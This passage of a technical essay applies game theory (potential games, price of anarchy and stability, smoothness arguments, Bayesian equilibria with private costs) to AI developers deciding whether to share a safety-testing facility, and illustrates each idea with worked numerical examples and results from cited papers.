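The same idea shows that developers can reach an equilibrium without any plan. Suppose they move one at a time, each making any change that lowers its own cost. Every move lowers the potential, so no arrangement can occur twice, and in a finite game the moves must eventually end. Three developers with two choices each have eight possible arrangements, so they must stop within seven moves. They stop only when no developer can improve by changing its own choice, which is an equilibrium. *Preference graphs* represents the argument as a network of arrangements, with an arrow for each profitable change. If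 the arrows never form a loop, at least one arrangement has no arrow leading out of it and is therefore an equilibrium.

The order of moves matters. In the assurance game, suppose A uses the facility while B tests alone. If both respond at the same time, A leaves because it is paying the whole bill, and B joins because it expects A to be there. They have swapped places and may swap back next year. A designer could prevent this by having developers commit in turn, each seeing the earlier commitments.

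Learning can be slow even in a potential game. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) shows that a standard family of learning rules, in which players gradually favour the actions that have done well so far, can take a very long time in the worst case. This should matter less to three developers with two choices each, although seven moves would still take a long time if each contract lasts a year.

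### Three developers leave a facility

In another hypothetical example, three developers start out sharing a facility that costs 61 a year, split equally. Testing alone would cost the first 60, the second 30 and the third 20.

| Users of the facility | Potential | Total cost | Next profitable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 111.8 | 61 | The third leaves and pays 20 instead of 20.33 |
| First and second | 111.5 | 81 | The second leaves and pays 30 instead of 30.50 |
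| First only | 111 | 111 | The first leaves and pays 60 instead of 61 |
| None | 110 | 110 | None |

The third developer saves 0.33 by leaving, but its departure raises the combined bill of the other two by 20.33. That leads the second developer to leave, and then the first. The potential falls at each step by exactly what the departing developer saves, but the three end up paying 49 more in total than at the start.

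More trust would not keep them together, because the third developer prefers to test alone even if it is certain that the others will stay. Once the second developer knows this, it expects to pay at least 30.50 and leaves as well, and the first is left with the whole bill. Testing alone is therefore the only equilibrium.

If the facility cost 59 instead of 61, the developers would join one by one instead of leaving. The first would join an empty facility to pay 59 instead of 60, the second would then join for 29.50, and the third for 19.67. The potential would fall from 110 with no users to about 108.2 with three, and the total cost would be 59. A difference of 2 in the facility's cost therefore determines whether the group pays 59 or 110.

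### Low potential and low cost

The potential function shows where selfish choices lead, which may be the worst arrangement available. In the open library, which is a prisoner's dilemma, contributing always raises a developer's own cost by a net 10, so ten times the number of contributors is an exact potential. This potential is lowest when nobody contributes, which is also when the total cost is highest, at 120.

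Developer A's cost in that game is 60, plus 10 if A contributes, minus 20 if B contributes. The last term doesn't affect A's choice, because A cannot change it. *Decomposition of games* (2019) describes terms that depend only on what other players do as nonstrategic. If each contribution saved the other developer 5 instead of 20, the potential and the equilibrium would stay the same, but two contributions would raise the total cost from 120 to 130, so the developers would be better off if neither contributed.

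Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, prove that this separation holds for finite games in general. They show that changing only the nonstrategic terms can make a game's equilibria coincide with its efficient outcomes, those in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A designer therefore cannot tell from developers' choices alone whether a subsidy is worth paying, because developers decline to contribute in both versions of the library. The designer would also need evidence of how much each contribution helps the other developers.

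When a game has several equilibria, the potential can also help predict which one developers will reach. Economists model occasional mistakes with logit response, in which players revise their choices one at a time and usually, but not always, pick the better option. If mistakes are rare, players in an exact potential game spend most of their time near the highest value of the potential. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a stag hunt in which the potential is highest when both hunters settle for hares.

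A more expensive facility can have the same problem. Suppose it costs 70, and each of two developers can test alone for 45. Sharing and testing alone are both equilibria, with total costs of 70 and 90, but the potential is 105 when they share and only 90 when they test alone. Suppose also that developers make mistakes, choosing an option that costs 10 less with odds of only about 2.7 to 1. Then both test alone about 72 percent of the time and both share only 16 percent. Sharing has the lower potential only when the facility costs less than 60, although it saves money at any cost below 90. At exactly 60, joining makes financial sense only if a developer is at least 50 percent confident that its competitor will join too.

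### When one developer wants what the other avoids

Rosenthal's construction requires every user to bear the same cost from sharing a resource. Queues at a test facility may break this condition, since a month's delay hurts some developers far more than others. Suppose two developers share a facility that costs 50, which saves each of them 25, but the resulting delays cost the first developer 5 and the second 20. Their net savings from sharing are 20 and 5. The game no longer has an exact potential, but it has a weighted one with weights in the ratio 4 to 1. If delays cost the second developer 30, it would prefer its competitor to stay away while its competitor still wanted to share, and no positive weights would give the game a weighted potential.

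Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, note that a potential function may not exist when cost functions differ between players. Their model is a weighted potential game in which drivers receive different private signals about road conditions but face the same travel times on each road. Developers are more like these drivers if they only know different things about a common hazard than if the same queue would harm them differently.

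The difficulty is greatest when a follower can learn from a leader. For example, a facility might cost 40, while testing alone would cost the leader 45 and the follower 30. If both use the facility, each pays 20, but the leader also loses 30 because the follower learns its methods. The table gives the leader's cost first.

| | Follower shares | Follower tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leader shares | 50, 20 | 40, 30 |
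| Leader tests alone | 45, 40 | 45, 30 |

The leader wants to use the facility only if the follower does not, and the follower wants to use it only if the leader does. If the facility starts empty, the leader joins and saves 5. The follower then joins and saves 10. The leader now leaves to save 5, and the follower, left with the whole bill, leaves to save 10. The facility is empty again and every move was profitable, so the game has no potential of any kind and no pure equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each developer joins with probability one half, and on average neither does better than by testing alone.

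Candogan and colleagues illustrate a similar conflict with two drivers choosing roads, where one tries to avoid the other, who wants to take the same road. They show that any finite game splits into a potential part, a nonstrategic part and a harmonic part, which contains the cycles. A purely harmonic game almost never has a pure equilibrium. An example is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

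### Games that nearly have a potential

Real developers will seldom fit Rosenthal's conditions exactly, so it matters whether the prediction survives small departures from them. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) define the distance between two games as the largest difference in what a player gains from the same change of its own choice. They find the closest potential game by convex optimisation, which computers handle efficiently. If that game is at distance δ and the original game has h arrangements, they prove that when players make improving changes one at a time, play eventually reaches arrangements in which no player can gain more than δh by changing its choice, and stays among them.

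The result depends on the game being close to a potential game. One of the paper's examples compares two games that are not close to potential games and differ only in a single payoff, which is slightly above zero in the first and slightly below it in the second. The first game settles down, but the second cycles forever, repeatedly returning to an arrangement in which one player can gain 2 by changing strategy.

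For the leader and follower, δ is a quarter of the leader's loss from exposure, because the gains around the four-step cycle add up to that loss and the nearest potential game spreads the correction evenly across the steps. If the loss is 10, then by the theorem they will settle where neither can save more than 10 by switching. They actually both share, and neither can save anything. If the loss is 30, the bound is 30, which rules out nothing because no move in the table saves more than 10. The bound also weakens quickly as developers are added, because it grows with the number of arrangements, and ten developers with two choices each have 1,024.

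Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, propose a measure that runs from 0 to 1. They take the gain from every possible single move, separate these gains into their potential and harmonic parts, and calculate

potentialness = size of potential part / (size of potential part + size of harmonic part),

where the size of each part is the square root of its sum of squares. Matching pennies scores 0 and the prisoner's dilemma scores 1. For the leader and follower, the score depends on how much the leader loses when the follower learns its methods.

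| Leader's loss from exposure | Potentialness | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Both share |
| 10 | 0.80 | Both share |
| 20 | 0.55 | Both share |
| 30 | 0.25 | None |

The equilibrium disappears once the loss exceeds 25, so stronger confidentiality at the facility could change the outcome even if some of the leader's methods still leaked.

Bichler and colleagues generated a million games with random payoffs for each combination of players and actions they studied, and ran a standard learning algorithm on samples. The algorithm rarely reached an equilibrium in games with potentialness below 0.4, but usually did above 0.6. Games with similar scores still varied considerably, so potentialness predicts the behavior of a large group of games better than that of a single game. Average potentialness also fell as they added players or actions, which is discouraging for a facility with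 many members, although real cost-sharing games have more structure than games with random payoffs.

Their results for private types are more encouraging. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins, much as all developers in a race spend compute but only one finishes first. When bidders knew each other's valuations, the game had low potentialness and no pure equilibrium, and the algorithm did not converge. When each bidder had two or four possible valuations and knew only its own, the game had a pure Bayes–Nash equilibrium, and the algorithm found it. Across the auctions and contests they studied, potentialness rose with the number of types.

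The leader and follower example suggests why private costs can help. Suppose the leader's cost of testing alone is equally likely to be 41 or 49, and the follower's is equally likely to be 26 or 34. Each knows only its own cost. There is now an equilibrium in which each developer shares if its cost is the higher figure and tests alone otherwise. The leader expects the follower to join half the time, so the facility costs the leader 45 on average, which is more than 41 but less than 49. The follower expects to pay 30, which is between 26 and 34. Neither developer randomises as it did before, because its private cost already makes its choice unpredictable to the other.

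Bichler and colleagues' finding comes from calculations rather than a general proof. The calculations covered two players with independent valuations, four possible bids and at most four types each, and considered only strategies in which a bidder with a higher valuation never bids less. None of the games involved a shared facility. The finding also doesn't mean that a designer should keep developers ignorant of each other's costs, since a stable arrangement can still be expensive.

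## How much is lost at equilibrium

Suppose three developers can each test alone for $60 million a year, or share a facility that costs $61 million a year and split the bill equally. If all three share, each pays about $20.33 million and would pay $60 million if it left. If all three test alone, each pays $60 million, and one that opened the facility alone would pay $61 million. Both arrangements are therefore equilibria, but the developers pay a total of $61 million a year when they share and $180 million when they test alone.

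The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 180/61, or about 2.95. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, and it is 1 here because sharing is an equilibrium and has the lowest possible total cost.

A designer that can recommend an arrangement and convince developers that the others will follow it should look at the price of stability. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, describe the best equilibrium as the best solution anyone can propose from which no participant would want to defect. An industry body that gets all three developers to sign up at one meeting can aim for 61. A funder that opens a facility and waits for customers has no such influence, so it should look at the price of anarchy and allow for 180.

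A recommendation would not help the uneven group from the previous section, whose costs of testing alone are 60, 30 and 20, because the group has only one equilibrium. That equilibrium costs 110, so both ratios are 110/61, or about 1.80. The group loses 49 a year, less than the 119 lost in the worst case above, but the designer cannot recover any of it without changing what developers pay or binding them to stay.

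### A limit on the loss from splitting fixed costs

Anshelevich and colleagues prove that when n players split fixed costs equally, the best equilibrium costs at most

H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

times the optimum. This harmonic bound holds for such games in general. The proof compares the total cost with Rosenthal's potential, which multiplies the cost of a facility with k users by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and leaves the costs of testing alone unchanged. The potential is therefore never below the total cost and never more than H(n) times as large.

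If developers start from the cheapest arrangement and make profitable moves until they reach an equilibrium, the potential can only fall, so

cost at the equilibrium ≤ potential at the equilibrium ≤ potential at the optimum ≤ H(n) × lowest possible cost.

For the uneven group, the first two quantities are both 110 and the last two are both about 111.8, so the bound is nearly exact. This group is a version of the worst case that Anshelevich and colleagues construct, in which player i can pay 1/i alone or share an option that costs slightly more than 1 in total. If the facility's cost fell from 61 towards 60, the ratio would rise towards H(3), which is 1.83. The bound on this ratio grows slowly with the number of developers, to 2.93 for ten and 5.19 for a hundred.

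The worst equilibrium can be much more expensive. Suppose three developers share an old facility that costs 150 when a new one would cost 50. Each pays 50 and would still pay 50 if it moved to the new facility alone, so all three may stay and together pay three times the minimum. With n developers, the total can reach n times the minimum but no more, because each developer could pay alone for whatever it uses in the cheapest arrangement. For ten developers, the limits are 10 times the minimum for the worst equilibrium and 2.93 for the best, so being able to recommend an equilibrium can matter more in a larger group.

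A designer without that power might still expect developers to reach the equilibrium with the lowest potential, because developers who make occasional mistakes tend to drift towards it. *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2014) defines the potential-optimal price of anarchy, which is calculated only over equilibria that minimise the potential. In the earlier example of two developers and a facility that costs 70, the price of stability is 1, but the potential-optimal price of anarchy is 90/70, or about 1.29. The harmonic bound also applies to this measure, because the lowest potential cannot exceed the potential at the optimum.

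The bound depends on how the facility's cost varies with its users. Two direct competitors might need separate secure rooms, for example, so the total cost depends on who joins as well as how many. *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (2014) studies this case when each user pays its Shapley value, the average cost it adds over all orders of arrival. If a newcomer never adds more cost to a larger group than to a smaller one, H(n) remains the bound on the price of stability. If a newcomer never adds less cost to a larger group, the bound is n, and with no restriction on how costs vary, it is n × H(n). For three developers, these bounds are 1.83, 3 and 5.5.

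Charging larger developers more can also weaken the result. Anshelevich and colleagues consider a rule that splits each bill in proportion to the users' weights, which might represent how much testing each developer does. The game may then have no potential function, and they construct cases in which the price of stability grows in proportion to the number of players. These cases need weights that increase exponentially from one player to the next, so modest differences in size need not raise the price of stability as much.

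They also show that finding a low-cost equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large network. This should not be a problem for a designer with three developers and one facility, who can check all eight arrangements by hand.

### Congestion on a shared cluster

Sharing a facility with a fixed cost lowers everyone's bill, but each additional user of a busy computing cluster makes everyone wait longer. An example named after the economist Arthur Pigou shows how much delay this can cause. Suppose many teams each have one small test job to run. On the shared cluster, the delay in days equals the fraction of all jobs sent there. On other machines, the delay is always one day.

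No team can do worse by choosing the cluster, so they all choose it and wait one day. If half of them used the other machines, those teams would still wait one day, but the rest would wait only half a day, and the average wait would be 0.75 days. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.75, or 4/3. A team that leaves the cluster speeds up the other teams' jobs but gains nothing itself. The price of stability is also 4/3 because the designer has no better equilibrium to recommend, although a toll on the cluster could create one.

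Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in networks with many small users and affine delays (a fixed part plus a part proportional to the load). Roughgarden's lecture *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2016) presents this as a representative result of the field.

A few large developers would probably lose less in Pigou's example. If three developers each control a third of the jobs and each minimises its own average delay, they send three quarters of the jobs to the cluster. The average delay is then 0.8125 days, 8 percent above the optimum, because each developer considers the delay its jobs cause one another. This requires each developer to schedule its jobs centrally. If its teams choose for themselves, the average delay is again a third above the optimum.

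### The smoothness argument

Developers that cannot divide their work between machines may lose more than a third. Roughgarden (2015), in a paper also called *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a general method for putting an upper bound on the loss, which he calls a smoothness argument. Let s be an equilibrium, s* the arrangement with the lowest total cost, and C(s) the total cost of s.

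First, imagine that developer i alone switches to what it would do in s*. It cannot gain, because s is an equilibrium, so its present cost is at most its cost after switching. Adding this up over all developers gives

C(s) ≤ the sum of Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where each term is the cost to developer i if it switches and the others stay put.

Next, find two numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that

the sum of Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

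A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if this holds for every pair of arrangements, whether or not they are equilibria. It limits how much the others' choices can raise the cost of switching. Combining the two inequalities and rearranging gives

C(s) ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)] × C(s*).

The earlier limit of n for fixed costs follows in the same way, with λ = n and μ = 0.

For congestion, suppose the delay on a machine with x users is ax + b, where neither a nor b is negative. Suppose also that z developers use the machine in s and y use it in s*. A developer that switches to the machine finds at most z + 1 users there, including itself, so the y developers would together face a delay of at most ay(z + 1) + by. For whole numbers of developers,

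y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The machine contributes ay² + by to the total delay in s* and az² + bz in s. Summing over all machines therefore shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) describes a known three-player game that reaches this limit. In a testing version of the game, each of three developers has its own pair of machines and can use either that pair or three machines from the others' pairs. The delay on each machine, in days, equals its number of users, and a developer's total delay is the sum across the machines it uses. If all three use their own pairs, each has a total delay of 2 days. If all three use the other machines, each has a total delay of 5 days, and would still have 5 if it alone switched to its own pair. Both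 arrangements are equilibria, with combined delays of 6 and 15 days.

Roughgarden emphasises that a price of anarchy means little unless players reach an equilibrium. They may fail to coordinate on one, and some games have no pure equilibrium. A smoothness argument partly solves this because it uses the equilibrium condition only to establish that no developer would gain by switching to its part in s*. The same limit therefore holds for the average cost over many rounds if developers learn well enough that, in the long run, none would have done better by sticking to a single choice. Similar arguments cover some games with private types.

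### A loss in the market for AI models

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies the price of anarchy to companies that sell access to language models. Its model concerns commercial services rather than safety testing, but it shows how to estimate the loss at equilibrium from data. Each provider chooses its test-time compute, which is the amount of computation a model uses to answer a question. More compute usually improves the answer. It also raises the price and the provider's profit on each answer.

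In one of their examples, a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly at a cost of $0.25 each, or 90 percent at a cost of $1. Users value each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and the provider charges its costs plus 25 percent. Welfare, the combined net benefit to the user and provider, is $1.15 at the cheaper setting and $0.80 at the expensive one. The provider chooses the expensive setting because it raises profit from about 6 cents to 25 cents and users still prefer it to anything the only competitor offers. With payoffs instead of costs, the price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by welfare at the equilibrium, which is 1.15/0.80, or about 1.44.

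They prove that the market is a kind of potential game, so providers that adjust one at a time reach an equilibrium. They then simulate markets of small open models, using published prices and the models' measured accuracy on school mathematics problems. With nine providers of models that do not use extended reasoning, the price of anarchy is 1.19, which means a welfare loss of 16 percent. With three providers of reasoning models, the inefficiency is about 0.6 percent.

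These numbers depend on assumptions about profit margins and the value of a correct answer, including that all users value accuracy equally. They also depend on the best possible outcome used for comparison. For the price of anarchy, this is the outcome when providers choose the best levels of compute but users keep choosing providers in the same way. Artola Velasco and colleagues also simulate an auction that changes how users and providers are matched by giving each task to the provider able to create the most welfare. The auction raises welfare by 25 percent in the first market and 4 percent in the second, in both cases more than the measured inefficiency. A low price of anarchy is therefore a poor reason to keep the current rules.

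### What the ratios leave out

Welfare in these simulations covers only users and providers, and the costs in the facility examples are only the developers' own. Suppose the three developers could run a smaller set of tests at the shared facility for 30 instead of 61, and no other arrangement would cost them less. If they all chose the smaller set, both ratios would be 1. But if it missed faults that the full tests would catch, and those faults cost the public 500 a year, the total cost to society would be 530 instead of 61.

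Neither ratio is much use when one outcome is a catastrophe. In the earlier racing example with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, each developer gets 0 in the equilibrium where both hold back and −50 in the equilibrium where both race. The ratio of their total costs is 100 to 0, which is undefined. A very low ratio can be misleading too. If the three developers saved a trivial amount on security at their facility and created a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion, their expected cost would rise by about 1, from 61 to 62, and the ratio would be only 1.02. A designer that wants to prevent rare disasters needs a separate limit on their probability.

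Costs that nobody can change also affect the ratios. If each of the three developers spends another 200 a year on safety work that it would do anyway, the worst equilibrium costs 780 and the best 661. The price of anarchy falls from 2.95 to 1.18, yet the developers face the same choices and still lose 119. Piliouras and colleagues criticise the measure for this reason. These costs don't affect the loss in dollars, which a designer should also use when comparing the loss with the cost of a remedy.

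Piliouras and colleagues find a related weakness in the 5/2 limit, which holds only if the fixed part of the delay is not negative. A secure test facility could easily break this condition. If each test takes one week and wiping the machines between users takes another, x users need 2x − 1 weeks, and the fixed part is −1. Once a model allows delays of this form, they show, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players who have two options each. In one of their games, each player's delay can be 1 in the good equilibrium and 20 in the bad one, where switching alone would raise it to 21.

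Their broader criticism is that the smoothness framework accepts outcomes that players could easily avoid. Suppose ten developers each choose one of two identical machines, and the delay in days equals the number of users on the machine. Splitting evenly gives a total delay of 50 days. If all ten choose the same machine, the total is 100, which is within 5/2 of the optimum and so counts as approximately optimal under the framework. Yet each developer waits 10 days, when tossing a coin to choose a machine would have guaranteed an expected wait of at most 5.5. The crowded outcome is not an equilibrium, since a developer who switched machines alone would wait only one day. The example shows that the 5/2 limit is a weak test of whether an outcome is acceptable, but not that developers would all end up on one machine.

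The loss also depends on how developers adjust their choices. With two identical machines and a very large number of users, the equilibrium is an even split, which is also the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues prove that users following a standard learning rule can overshoot if they respond too strongly to recent delays, so that most of them crowd onto one machine and then the other. When delay is proportional to load, the average delay approaches twice the optimum as users respond more strongly, even though the price of anarchy is 1. Three developers with annual contracts are unlikely to behave like this, but automated systems that send jobs to whichever cluster was recently less busy might.

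In other cases, the price of anarchy overstates the likely loss. Piliouras and colleagues show that the standard worst-case equilibria for congestion are unstable. In the game with the three pairs of machines, the bad equilibrium depends on an exact tie. If one developer returns to its own pair, each of the others saves 2 days by doing the same. The bad equilibrium at the facility that costs 61 is slightly more stable, because a developer that joins alone pays 1 more, but a small chance that others will join outweighs the extra payment.

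The price of anarchy does not measure how hard it is to leave a bad equilibrium. Suppose each of the three developers can test alone for 60 and thinks that each of the other two will independently join a shared facility with probability p. If the facility costs F, a developer that joins expects to pay F(1 − p + p²/3). The table shows how large p must be before joining is worthwhile.

| Cost of the facility | Price of anarchy | Annual loss if all test alone | Probability needed to join |
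|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 2.95 | 119 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.80 | 80 | 48% |
| 150 | 1.20 | 30 | 83% |

The price of anarchy is highest when the developers are easiest to persuade to join. At a cost of 61, a credible announcement by one developer could be enough to bring in the others. At 150, the price of anarchy is much lower, but a designer would have to make each developer almost certain that both competitors will join.

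## Equilibrium when each developer's costs are private

A developer that doesn't know its competitor's cost of testing alone has to guess whether that competitor will join a shared facility. In the two-developer example from the first section, the facility costs $50 million a year, and its users split the cost. Testing alone costs a high type $45 million and a low type $20 million. Each developer knows its own type and believes the other is equally likely to be high or low.

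A low type never joins, because even half of the facility's bill, 25, is more than it would pay by staying out. A high type's competitor is also a high type half the time, so if it thinks a high-type competitor would join with probability p, its chance of sharing the bill is p/2. It then expects to pay 50 − 12.5p if it joins, which is less than the 45 it would pay by staying out only if p is above 0.4. The threshold was 0.2 when each developer knew that the other had high costs.

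There are two pure Bayes–Nash equilibria, one in which high types join and one in which nobody does. The table gives the developers' total cost in each.

| Types | Probability | High types join | Nobody joins | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1/4 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| One high, one low | 1/2 | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| Both low | 1/4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | | 57.5 | 65 | 47.5 |

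Even in the better equilibrium, a high type that meets a low type pays the full 50, which is more than testing alone would have cost. It joins because it cannot tell its competitor's type in advance. In a third equilibrium, each high type joins with probability 0.4. High types pay 45 on average whether they join or test alone, so the expected total is again 65.

### A potential for private types

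Syrgkanis (2015), in *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information*, extends potential functions to this kind of problem. In what he calls a Bayesian potential game, a player's type determines which actions it can take, but the cost of any given combination of actions does not depend on types. These costs must have an exact potential Φ. He also assumes types are independent and everyone knows their probabilities.

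If s lists the developers' strategies and t their types, so that s(t) lists their actions, the expected potential is

Ψ(s) = E[Φ(s(t))],

where E is the average over all possible types. When one developer changes its strategy, its cost and Φ change by the same amount for every t, so their averages do too. The game in which developers choose whole strategies is therefore a potential game with potential Ψ. The strategies with the lowest Ψ form a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, because if any type could lower its expected cost by acting differently, changing the strategy for that type would lower Ψ further.

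In the example, the expected potential Ψ is 65 when nobody joins. If developer A joins whenever it is a high type, its cost rises by 5 half the time, so Ψ rises by 2.5 to 67.5. If B then does the same, its cost falls by an average of 7.5 half the time, so Ψ falls by 3.75 to 63.75. No other pair of strategies has a lower Ψ, so minimizing Ψ selects the better equilibrium.

Rosenthal's potential still applies when testing costs are private, although such costs seem to break the rule that types affect only the available actions. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) describes how to satisfy the rule by treating each combination of a type and an action as a separate action. "Test alone for 45" and "test alone for 20" become different actions, and each type can choose only the one that matches its cost.

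If each developer privately knows how much it would lose when a competitor sees its methods, the game has no exact potential, for the same reason as with unequal queueing delays, and relabelling cannot create one. A private cost of preparing models for the facility does not rule out an exact potential, provided the developer incurs it whether or not its competitor joins.

### A limit on the cost of the best equilibrium

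To compare the best equilibrium with the optimum, Syrgkanis adds a step to the argument that Anshelevich and colleagues used for public costs. Let C be the total cost of an arrangement, and suppose that the potential always satisfies

λC ≤ Φ ≤ μC.

These λ and μ measure how closely the potential follows total cost, and are unrelated to the λ and μ of the smoothness argument. Let K(s) be the expected total cost of strategies s. Call the strategies with the lowest expected potential s\*, and let s̃ be the strategies that fully cooperative developers would choose if each knew only its own type. Then

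K(s\*) ≤ Ψ(s\*)/λ ≤ Ψ(s̃)/λ ≤ (μ/λ)K(s̃).

The outer steps use the limits on the potential, and the middle step holds because s\* has the lowest expected potential of all strategies. If types were public, we could now compare the equilibrium directly with the cheapest arrangement. When types are private, the developers generally cannot carry out that arrangement, because it may require each of them to know the others' types. The information gap measures this obstacle as K(s̃) divided by the expected optimum, so the best equilibrium costs at most μ/λ times the information gap times the expected optimum.

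Cooperative developers in the example would always share the facility, for a cost of 50. They would waste 10 whenever both were low types, but any attempt to avoid that waste would sometimes leave one of them paying for the facility alone. The information gap is therefore 50/47.5, or about 1.05. With two users, the potential lies between 1 and 1.5 times the total cost, so the chain of inequalities becomes

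57.5 ≤ 63.75 ≤ 75 ≤ 1.5 × 50.

By the theorem, the best equilibrium costs at most 75/47.5, or about 1.58, times the optimum. Its actual cost is 1.21 times the optimum, and most of the gap between the two figures comes from the middle step. The strategies that cooperative developers would choose have a high potential because low types would want to abandon them.

### Ignorance and self-interest

The same example can show how much of the loss comes from private information and how much from self-interest.

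| Developers | What each knows | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Both types | 47.5 |
| Cooperative | Its own type | 50 |
| Self-interested, best equilibrium | Both types | 55 |
| Self-interested, best equilibrium | Its own type | 57.5 |
| Self-interested, worst equilibrium | Its own type | 65 |

When costs are public, two high types can share for a combined cost of 50, and two low types test separately for 40. A mixed pair also tests separately, for 65, because the low type refuses to join and the high type knows it. The average combined cost is 55.

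Private information adds 2.5 to the expected loss whether or not the developers cooperate. Cooperative developers lose 10 a quarter of the time, when they share even though both are low types. Self-interested developers lose 5 half the time, when a high type opens the facility and nobody else joins. The two expected losses are equal only because of the numbers in this example.

Self-interest adds 7.5, and ending up in the worse equilibrium adds another 7.5. Publishing everyone's costs could save at most 2.5, even if it had no other effect on the competition, so for this pair a designer would gain more by getting low types to join.

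### When costs move together

The information gap can be much larger than 1.05. Syrgkanis finds limits on the gap for networks whose users share the cost of building links. In one such game, each player has a private location and must connect it to a common hub. Before learning their locations, the players could draw a hypothetical set of locations from the known probabilities and plan the cheapest network for it. Each player would then learn its real location and connect it to the planned network by the shortest link.

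On average, the planned network costs as much as the true optimum, and Syrgkanis shows that the added links cost at most twice that. The information gap is therefore at most 3, however many players there are. If each player must instead connect a private pair of locations, the gap is at most 5, provided all the pairs come from the same probability distribution. In both cases, the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimum grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of players, as it does when types are public.

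These limits require independent types. Without independence, the four-part inequality above would still hold, but its information gap could become large. AI developers' costs may well be correlated, for instance when a breakthrough gives several of them new models at once.

Suppose nine developers can each test a new model alone for 10, or use a shared facility that costs 30 in any year it opens. With probability 2/3, only one developer, chosen at random, has a new model to test. With probability 1/3, all nine do. Someone who could see every developer's plans would open the facility only when all nine have a model, at an average cost of 16.7 a year. If developers see only their own plans, their best option is to use the facility whenever they have a model, which costs 30 every year.

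The information gap is 30/16.7, or 1.8. A developer with a new model correctly infers an 82 percent chance that the year is busy. In a quiet year, the only developer with a new model reasons the same way and opens the facility for a single test. If each developer still had about a 41 percent chance of having a new model, but independently of the others, the gap would be only 1.10.

The gap in this example grows roughly as half of √n when there are n developers, a facility costs as much as √n separate tests, and busy years occur with probability 1/√n. Fujii proves a similar result for games in which outcomes are measured by welfare instead of cost and returns diminish, so a contribution adds less when others have already contributed more. If types are independent, players who cooperate but know only their own types can always reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible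 welfare. If types are correlated, the guaranteed share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

One of Fujii's examples shows where the 63 percent comes from. To adapt it to testing, suppose each developer has the skills to test for a few hazards on a long list but can take on only one, and only that developer knows which hazards it can test for. Welfare is the number of hazards that at least one developer tests for. In a large group, a coordinator who knew everyone's skills could almost always assign each developer a different hazard. When skills are private, some developers choose the same hazard, and the group covers only about 63 percent of the list.

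Correlation between the developers' types can also reduce the loss from private information. In the two-developer example, suppose the types match with probability q instead of one half. The cost is then 70 − 25q in the better equilibrium and 50 − 5q at the optimum. At q = 0.8 the costs are 50 and 46, and at q = 1 both are 45, because each developer can infer the other's type from its own. A designer would therefore need to know how the developers' costs are related as well as how much they vary.

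### Why worst-case limits survive

The smoothness argument bounds the cost of the worst equilibrium by having each developer consider switching alone to its part in the lowest-cost arrangement. When types are private, a developer cannot work out its part. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (Syrgkanis, 2012) solves this problem by using imaginary types, and Roughgarden independently obtained overlapping results.

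Each developer could deviate by drawing hypothetical types for the others from the common prior, finding the lowest-cost arrangement for those types and its own real type, and playing its part in it. In equilibrium, this deviation cannot lower its expected cost. Because types are independent, the developer's real type and the hypothetical ones together have the same distribution as a random set of types drawn from the prior, and they are independent of what its real competitors do.

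To complete the argument for costs, Syrgkanis uses a condition called universal smoothness. Let a be any arrangement possible for one set of types and b any arrangement possible for another set. The condition is

the sum of cᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(b) + μC(a),

where each term is what developer i would pay if it switched to its part in b while the others stayed with a. Averaging over real and imaginary types gives

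K(s) ≤ λ × expected optimum + μK(s)

for any equilibrium s. The price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ), just as with public types.

Syrgkanis also proves a version for payoffs that requires only ordinary smoothness within each set of types. The proof relies on no type gaining by imitating another. For costs, the same step gives an inequality in the wrong direction, because imitation can only raise a developer's expected cost, so congestion games need the stronger condition.

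They often satisfy it. Syrgkanis shows that known limits for congestion games carry over when each player's amount of traffic is private. In testing, that traffic would be the amount of work a developer has to run. The 5/2 limit for affine delays also carries over if each developer privately knows which machines its jobs can use, because the inequality behind that limit compares the numbers of users on each machine and holds whatever the developers' types are. For two developers that split a fixed bill, the same reasoning shows that the worst equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum. In the example, the worst equilibrium costs 65/47.5, or about 1.37, times the optimum.

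Syrgkanis concludes that for some classes of games the guarantee does not depend on what players know. Private information can still do harm, because the guarantee is set by the worst game in a class, and a particular game can become much less efficient while staying within it. In the facility example, the limit of 2 holds whether costs are public or private, but private costs make the best equilibrium more expensive.

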